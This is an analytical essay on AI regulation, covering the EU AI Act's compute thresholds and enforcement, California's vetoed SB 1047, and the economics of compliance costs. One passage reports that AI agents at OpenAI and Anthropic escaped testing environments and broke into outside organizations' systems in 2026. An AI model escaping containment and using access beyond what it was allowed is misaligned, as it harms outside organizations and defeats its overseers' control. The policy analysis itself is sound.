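The AI Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 treat 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model which can generate language or images is general-purpose. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, all such providers must have technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two, unless the model poses systemic risk.

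The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as the European Commission's *Article 51* explains. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's concerns include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that escapes human control, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

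The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the drafters thought this reasonable because developers allocate computing power well before training starts. The duty to notify can therefore begin before the model exists, which makes this a rule about development.

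A provider may, however, contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* gives the criteria, which include the number of parameters (weights), the data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of business users. In principle, the EU regulates models based on their capability and reach, and uses the operation count as a first guess.

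A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

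The signatures are hard to interpret. Google and Microsoft can afford compliance, and a believer in regulatory capture would expect them to sign. Mistral, a French competitor, is a better test because it is much smaller. It signed even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders only weeks before in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. That suggests the company found the code tolerable, or at least less trouble than proving compliance on its own.

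### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. That access can include source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The office is small for this work: 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

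The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright.

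OpenAI and Anthropic have since received the closest attention. In the summer of 2026, agents at both companies escaped testing environments and broke into the systems of outside organizations. Citing a Euronews story, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored. One question is whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

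In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relayed the Bloomberg story. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

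The investigations may fail because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no jurisdiction over the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which gives the Commission a second argument. But a company that meant to keep its agents inside a closed environment could reply that it never intended a real-world test.

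If the lawyers are right, Europe's rules on AI development do not cover some harm that occurred during development. The EU would have made the mistake that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes, which is to assume that risk begins when a product enters the market. This does little to support the "regulating math" argument, because a rule on how customers use AI would not have covered those incidents either.

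### The delayed half of the AI Act

Another part of the AI Act classifies AI systems by what they are for. Systems used in areas such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services count as "high-risk" and must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. This is closer to what Perault asks for, since the intended use triggers the duties, but developers must meet many of them before anyone uses the system.

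In July 2026 an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the 10^25 presumption. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The previous dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The same law banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

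The Commission had justified the delay partly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Those standards were bound to be hard to write, because the high-risk rules cover employers, schools, banks and their suppliers across many industries, while the systemic-risk rules cover a short list of AI companies. The delay fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's suspicion that use rules may cost more in total, but it is weak evidence, because business lobbying also contributed to it, and companies affected by a broad rule have more votes and trade associations behind them.

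### Why governments count operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a careful case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and more capable models can do more kinds of harm. A developer can easily calculate training compute before training begins, while a serious test for dangerous capabilities takes experts, time and a finished model. Outsiders can also check the amount to some extent, because a large run uses many chips and a lot of electricity. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and most academics.

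Heim and Koessler concluded that governments should use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. By that standard the American order was well designed, because it required little more than information from developers. The EU imposes heavier duties on providers of models above its threshold but lets them argue that those duties should not apply.

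Outside checking is still easier in theory than in practice. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. For now, if a company says its model took 9 × 10^24 operations, regulators largely take its word for it.

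### How many developers the thresholds cover

By June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral had each trained at least one. Far fewer models had passed 10^26, and xAI's Grok 3 was the clearest case. Many of these compute figures are estimates, because companies have mostly stopped publishing them.

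The number of models covered by the EU's rule will probably grow a lot. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 would exceed the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. The EU threshold, which once covered only a handful of frontier models, would then cover many ordinary ones. This matters for the entrenchment claim because a rule that exempts every start-up at first can later cover some of them without any change in its wording.

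### A weakening proxy

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She showed that small models often outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier, which made compute an unreliable guide to capability and an even less certain guide to risk. Later developments have mostly supported this point. She also objected that setting a threshold above every model then in use drew attention away from the harms those models were causing and toward hypothetical future dangers.

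Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that this requirement halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of ten in about 27 months. A capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would have taken about 10^25 by the start of 2026, and its cost would have dropped from $140 million to $14 million even without better chips. The estimate is rough. The plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take anywhere from a year and a half to nearly four years.

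The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with leading American models. DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Applying the formula given earlier to the model's published size and data yields about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. R1, a model built on V3, rivaled OpenAI's best released reasoning system in January 2025.

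Distillation weakens the proxy further. A developer has a large model produce answers and then trains a smaller model to imitate them, so the smaller model gets some of the benefit of the computing used to train the large one. DeepSeek did this with R1 and released the small models openly. Under the Commission's guidelines, Technology's Legal Edge explains, a smaller variant counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from did. This addresses part of the problem, but such a rule is much harder to apply to an outsider who collects a model's answers through a paid account.

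Modification raises a similar difficulty. The guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The outside developers who changed the Qwen 2 model's answers about Taiwan used around 0.03% of that. So a person who fine-tunes the safeguards out of an open-weight model will almost never come near the threshold. This protects the hobbyists Howard worries about, but it leaves the original release as the only point where the compute rules apply.

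Models also often give better answers when they compute for longer before replying. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this method prominent, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose steadily with the extra computing. Two people can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same weights, depending on how much computing each uses, and neither threshold counts computing done at the time of use. Even within one company, the model trained with more compute is no longer reliably the more capable one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model, because the company had put more effort into the later stages of training.

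How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Compute remains a fair guide for a legislature that wants to find the few companies likely to encounter new dangers first, because those companies combine better methods with enormous numbers of chips. But if the goal is to catch every model that can help with a particular weapon, a fixed threshold will miss more of them each year. Heim and Koessler mostly defend the first use, and Hooker's criticism is strongest against the second.

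### Adjusting or replacing the count

The AI Act allows for its compute threshold going out of date. The Commission may amend it, and the Act's preamble calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve and for supplementing it with benchmarks, according to Mishcon de Reya. The threshold is still 10^25. Correcting it is difficult partly because its two problems call for opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a smaller run can now produce a dangerous model, while the growing number of unremarkable models above it is a reason to raise it.

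A moving threshold would deal with the second problem. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little growth. Hooker also favored thresholds that move with the field, combined with other measures of risk. But a company could not be sure whether a rule applied to it without knowing how much compute its biggest rival had used, which the rival would probably keep secret.

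Direct tests of capability address the first problem and measure something much closer to what lawmakers care about. The Commission's power to designate smaller models already allows for them. But someone has to build the tests and keep them current, and the results arrive after training, so a duty to protect the model's weights during training needs another trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their research spending avoids measuring models, but it would miss a developer that spends little, such as DeepSeek. State laws have moved partway toward this approach by considering a company's revenue as well as compute, while SB 1047 in California combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million.

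## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

Biden's executive order mostly asked developers for information. SB 1047 would have legally required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The California legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Software developers and investors developed much of the "regulating math" argument while campaigning against the bill. The a16z partner Anjney Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called for "zero liability at the model layer" and for laws aimed at "misuses, not models".

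### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so salaries and data did not count. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the operation count would at first have decided which models were covered. If rents had halved, the same run would have cost $70 million and the bill would not have applied to it.

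A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would itself have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds for training and fine-tuning every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

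SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers. The developer also had to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. It had to write and follow a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish the protocol without trade secrets or anything that would endanger the public. The bill did not require the state to approve the protocol or license the model.

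The bill also set duties for the developer to meet before releasing the model or using it, even internally, for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it in these ways.

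The bill would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that made a critical harm more likely.

The bill defined critical harm narrowly. The definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

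The attorney general would enforce these requirements through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a $140 million run, that is $14 million or $42 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order even before any harm occurred. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

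### How the drafts changed

Many of the attacks on SB 1047 concern provisions that are not in the final bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions from June to August alone. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* attacked an earlier draft that also covered models with "similar performance" to a 10^26 model, which could have included much cheaper ones. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* attacked another provision that was later removed, a "limited duty exemption" that its signatories said would have made developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

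The biggest changes came in mid-August, and Anthropic had asked for several of them. In a July letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood. The company wanted the state to let developers write their own protocols and to hold them responsible mainly after a catastrophe, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The table's description of the July draft is based on that letter and a16z's letter of August 2.

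| Subject | July draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Reasonable care |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Penalties without actual harm | Available for a failure to meet the standards | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
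| Fine-tuner becomes a developer | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

Midha, Y Combinator, Howard, a16z's lawyers and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li all published their best-known criticisms before these amendments, so they could not have known what the final bill would contain. People who still repeat those criticisms have less excuse, because they can read the final text.

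### Startups

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter against the bill, and about 140 AI startups signed it. Senator Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that a $100 million threshold covered "only large labs, not startups". a16z (2024) answered that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors.

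The bill applied based on what a company spent on computing to train a single model, not on how much money it had raised. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). It would have had to spend more than two-fifths of that on computing for one model before the bill applied. A few young companies, such as Musk's xAI, could afford that, but they are not the small firms a16z's argument is about.

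a16z also warned that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, since three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That figure was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and a16z compared it with the compute used to train whole models from scratch. The firm's comparison with 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would catch today's smartphones, goes wrong in a similar way. Those controls counted operations per second, while SB 1047 counted the total used in training. At the 15.8 trillion operations a second that a16z quotes for an iPhone 14, the phone would take about 200,000 years to reach 10^26.

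The firm also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This is wrong about the final bill, which places the duties on developers and does not count someone who modifies a model cheaply as a developer.

The concern that the bill would have hurt small firms indirectly is harder to dismiss. As a16z pointed out, a startup that builds its product on a large company's model could lose access if a court ordered the model shut down. The company might also decide not to release its next model. Li raised a similar worry about universities, which train small models themselves but study large open-weight ones. How serious these effects would have been depends on how the bill would have affected open models.

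### Prison for perjury

Y Combinator claimed in a letter opposing the bill that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*). This was false even of the draft Y Combinator was opposing, which would have required company officers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, and Wiener replied that it doesn't include wrong predictions or honest mistakes.

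a16z's lawyers largely accepted his account of the law and fell back on a better argument. The certificate had to describe how much harm a model might cause and how likely the safeguards were to fail, and nobody can state such things precisely. Officers who feared prosecution would list every conceivable danger, as companies already do in financial filings, and readers would learn little from the list. The amendments replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one, so the claim about jail no longer had any basis, though cautious lawyers would probably have padded the statements anyway.

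### The shutdown rule and open models

Li (2024) wrote in an August 6 Fortune op-ed that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source software, because programmers would hesitate to build on a program that someone might delete. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that Y Combinator's letter called the same rule a "de facto ban on open-source AI development".

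Wiener had answered in July that the rule applied only to models in the developer's control. That was his intention, but a16z's lawyers noticed that the draft set this limit only for modified copies, not for the original model. The final definition covers only models "controlled by a developer" in both cases, so developers would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener presented this change, along with the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, as a response to open-source developers' concerns.

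a16z also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, since hackers could exploit them too. That was a good objection to the Clipper chip's built-in government access, but a developer could satisfy SB 1047 by being able to stop its own servers, which does not require it to build anything into the model. The company would have to guard its controls against intruders, but it has to do that already.

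The shutdown rule would not have ended open models, but the condition on release was a more serious threat to them. A developer could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or certain modified copies of it, would enable a critical harm. When Wiener wrote his letter, no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations, so the bill would not have affected any existing open-weight model. It could have blocked the release of a future one if tests showed that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards.

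Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), objected to the amended bill partly on this ground. They credited Wiener with improving it but argued that developers would still turn to closed models, and that people in other states could publish modified models that Californians would download. The second problem does limit what any one state can do. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, much as Howard does.

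The bill's wording does not make clear whether developers outside California could have ignored it. Wiener said the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based, so moving to Texas would not avoid it. a16z pointed out that the draft had no clause saying this, and that courts presume a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The final bill had no such clause either. The firm also feared that companies would withhold products from Californians. It had some evidence for this, since Apple and Meta had recently kept AI products out of the EU because of EU rules.

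### Liability for misuse

Midha compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident involving a modified car. Li wrote that the bill made a model's original developer liable along with anyone who misused it, even though no developer could predict every use. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms, not to predict every use.

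Marcus was right about the duties. A developer would not have been liable merely because a swindler used its model to write letters or a student used it to make a deepfake. But the penalties were somewhat broader than he and Wiener suggested. Wiener wrote in a July letter that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic read the same draft as allowing large penalties even when nobody had been harmed. Even under the final text, a penalty required only that a violation cause some injury or property damage, not a critical harm. If a developer had failed to secure its weights and a thief had used them to steal from a bank, the attorney general could at least have sought a penalty.

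Wiener also argued that the bill added little, because anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. a16z replied, correctly, that tort law often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have a contract. But that rule would not much help a developer sued by victims of a biological attack, who would have physical injuries and no contract with the company. a16z's stronger argument was that the bill's audits, mandatory protocols and penalties payable to the state would be new.

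Anthropic made the most direct case against "zero liability". It wrote in July that courts rightly don't hold a laptop manufacturer liable when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. But AI developers can train a model to refuse to help, Anthropic argued, so they should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This answers the hammer comparison well for models that a company runs on its own servers, but less well for open-weight models, because anyone can train the refusals away.

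### Modified models

When a company publishes the weights of a covered model, another company may fine-tune them. If the second company uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spends more than $10 million, it becomes a developer with its own duties. If it spends more than $10 million but uses fewer operations, the result is a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duty of care extends to it. At the rental price used earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so this extended duty covers projects costing roughly $10 million to $42 million, and few fine-tuning projects cost that much.

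Cheap fine-tuning projects are the worrying ones because they are enough to remove a model's safeguards. Read literally, the bill's final definition of a derivative excluded the copies they produce. A copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake. Other sections required developers to test for the risks of modification in general, including the removal of safeguards, and the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. An attorney general could also have argued that the original model "materially enabled" the harm, even if the modified copy was not legally a derivative. The defense would have replied that the legislature set an explicit cost threshold and must have intended it to apply.

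It is hard to say which side would have won. The outcome would have determined whether a company such as Meta was responsible for what other people did with nearly every altered copy of its large open models.

Even if the original developer was responsible, it would have had to show reasonable care, not guarantee a result. Howard's microwave comparison was about a draft that, by his account, required assurance even after someone had changed up to a quarter of the weights. The final bill contains no such figure. But it did not settle whether a developer can ever reasonably publish weights knowing that someone will remove the safeguards. A sensible court would probably have asked what the model could do without them. Release would have been easy to defend if tests showed that the model gave no real help with weapons, and very hard to defend if they showed that it did.

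Howard proposed a compromise that would make developers responsible for how others use unmodified versions of their models. This concedes more than Midha does. But it would also release the developer from responsibility once an attacker had spent an afternoon fine-tuning the model, the case that most worried the bill's supporters.

### Who lobbied which way

Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture". a16z's essay on the "precautionary empire" describes a "baptists and bootleggers" dynamic, in which sincere campaigners argue publicly for regulation while others back it to protect their market share. If that was happening in California, the largest AI companies should have supported the bill, or at least been unconcerned about it.

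Large tech companies mostly opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill by the summer of 2024. According to The Markup (2024), Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta said it would deter innovation. Meta remained opposed after the amended bill passed. Transformer also noted that a16z and Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of small companies, both owned stakes in OpenAI.

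OpenAI opposed the bill on August 21, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had the year before asked Congress to license advanced models. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, because the risks concerned national security, and the states to deal with matters such as biased hiring and deepfakes. It did not claim that the law should leave development alone. But because Congress had passed no rules for frontier models and showed little sign of doing so, OpenAI was in practice asking for voluntary commitments to continue.

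On the same day, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It valued the requirement that developers publish a protocol and be honest about it, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public about their tests. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred and that auditors might focus on the wrong things. CalMatters (2024) reports that the bill had the support of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and of Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to affect.

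This record counts against the simple version of the capture claim, because companies with large legal teams fought a law that was supposed to protect them from rivals with fewer lawyers. The bill could still have entrenched them, since a company may oppose a cost even if it hurts smaller rivals more. The companies' positions also don't divide neatly by size. Meta gave away its model weights, so it had the most to lose from liability for modified copies, while Anthropic sold access to models on its own servers and had less to fear. Musk had warned about AI for years but was also feuding with OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

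Anthropic's influence on the text is better evidence of capture than anyone's support for the bill. The company would have been regulated by the bill, and it asked for changes and got many of them. Consumer Watchdog complained in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* that the bill had been weakened. But a company trying to keep newcomers out would have asked for different changes, because these eased the requirements for every covered company, and the $10 million threshold Anthropic proposed for fine-tuning helped smaller firms.

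Lofgren and Eshoo raised a longer-term worry that if only a few large firms have to comply, those firms will have both the motive and the means to influence the regulator. The bill barred members of its nine-person board from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated, though it reserved one seat for someone from the AI industry. Such a rule helps prevent open conflicts of interest but does less to reduce the regulator's dependence on the companies for expertise. It was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

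### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but did not adopt its opponents' argument. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in risks to national security. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate.

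One of Newsom's objections was that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Those criteria are sensible for a law on hiring or medical software, but they fit the harms in SB 1047 badly. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home, and the model that answers may be the same one that summarizes other people's e-mail. The developer would have tested that model as a whole for dangerous capabilities, not each basic function separately. Newsom's criteria would also have missed the theft of a model that nobody had deployed.

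Newsom had a stronger case when he warned that small, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the public could get a false sense of security. SB 1047 lacked the separate, much lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models. Updating the operation count, which the bill allowed from 2027, would not have solved this because the $100 million minimum would have stayed in place. DeepSeek's V3, with a reported training cost of $5.6 million, would have been exempt however capable it was. The minimum was meant to reassure startups and was the bill's best answer to the entrenchment claim, but it was also the main cause of the gap Newsom criticized.

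A legislature can defend such a gap if the most expensive models are likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, and if it passes other laws for other risks. The second condition partly held. Senator Wiener told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that some 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto. California could have had both use rules and development rules.

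TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener complained that the veto message faulted his bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, since a law can burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones, but fixing both problems would have required a more complicated and probably more intrusive law. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and appointed a group of experts, including Li, to help write them. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that a16z had invested in Li's startup, which her op-ed had not mentioned. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by Wiener that relies mainly on disclosure.

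## What two use-based laws cost: the GDPR and Colorado's AI Act

Supporters of the "regulating math" argument predict that rules on developing AI will slow innovation and entrench large companies more than rules on its use will. Most AI development rules are too new for their effects to be measured, but economists have for years studied a large use-based law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It took effect in May 2018 and governs what organizations do with information about people, whatever software they use. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 specifically covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment.

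Both laws apply because of what someone does with data or software, regardless of how much computing went into a model. But neither is purely a use rule. The GDPR also applies when a company trains a model on personal data, and Colorado put duties on the developers of AI systems as well as on the businesses using them.

### Why fixed costs favor large firms

The entrenchment claim depends on fixed costs, such as the $1 million-a-year compliance program described earlier. The table shows how that program would affect three companies that each earn 15% of revenue as profit before paying for it.

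| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 67% |
| $100 million | 1% | 6.7% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.67% |

The largest company can recover the money by raising prices 0.1%, while the smallest would have to raise them 10%, give up most of its profit or leave the market. A cost proportional to revenue would not give any company this advantage. The arithmetic is the same whether the $1 million pays for testing a model or for explaining loan refusals to customers.

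Compliance costs rise with a firm's size, but much more slowly than revenue. Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, a review of the GDPR's economics that Amazon paid for, report that Fortune 500 companies spent an average of $15.8 million preparing for the law, while small and medium-sized firms spent between $550,000 and $3 million. The Fortune 500 average is about 29 times the low end of that range, although many of those companies were thousands of times larger than the small firms. Decarolis and Firullo caution that systematic evidence on direct costs is limited, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

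Legislators often respond by exempting small firms, but a company then faces the full cost as soon as it outgrows the exemption. Suppose the $1 million cost starts at $10 million of revenue. With the same 15% margin, a company just below that threshold earns about $1.5 million, and a company just above it earns about $500,000. A company that crosses the threshold has to reach $16.7 million in revenue to earn $1.5 million again. An owner who expects to reach only $12 million would earn more by staying below the threshold.

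The added cost of crossing a revenue threshold matters less when the threshold is high. At $500 million of revenue, the same company would need to grow by only 1.3%, to $506.7 million, to offset it.

### French firms with 49 employees

French labor law has a step of this kind, because many duties begin when a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to study whether firms innovate less when growth would bring new duties. They measured innovation by patent applications. Their data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology think tank.

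The share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms usually innovate more when their market grows, because a new product can reach more buyers. Aghion and colleagues also found that this response was much weaker among firms just under the threshold, presumably because acting on the opportunity would have pushed them over it.

In the working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules lowered innovation in the whole French economy by about 5.4%. Four-fifths of the loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from the economy having more small firms and fewer new ones. Only incremental innovation fell. That fits a rule with a size threshold, since a modest improvement that takes a firm from 48 employees to 52 may not earn enough to cover the cost of the new duties, while a breakthrough that takes it to 200 will.

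This is good evidence that a size threshold can deter growth, because firms with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise much alike. The 5.4% figure is specific to French labor law and can't be applied to AI. The harm a threshold does depends on how many firms are near it, and far more firms have about 50 employees than are about to train a frontier model.

A compute threshold is also easier to stay under than a headcount threshold. A start-up could avoid the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by stopping training at 9 × 10^24 and lose very little capability, whereas a firm that stays under a headcount threshold by not hiring loses sales. So a compute threshold probably deters less growth, but it is easier to evade.

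### What the GDPR requires, and why its effects are hard to measure

The GDPR defines personal data as any data relating to a person, including the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize visitors. People can see, correct, delete and move the data a company holds about them. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data. It must also minimize its use of data, report breaches within 72 hours and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The law also applies to foreign companies that target people in the EU.

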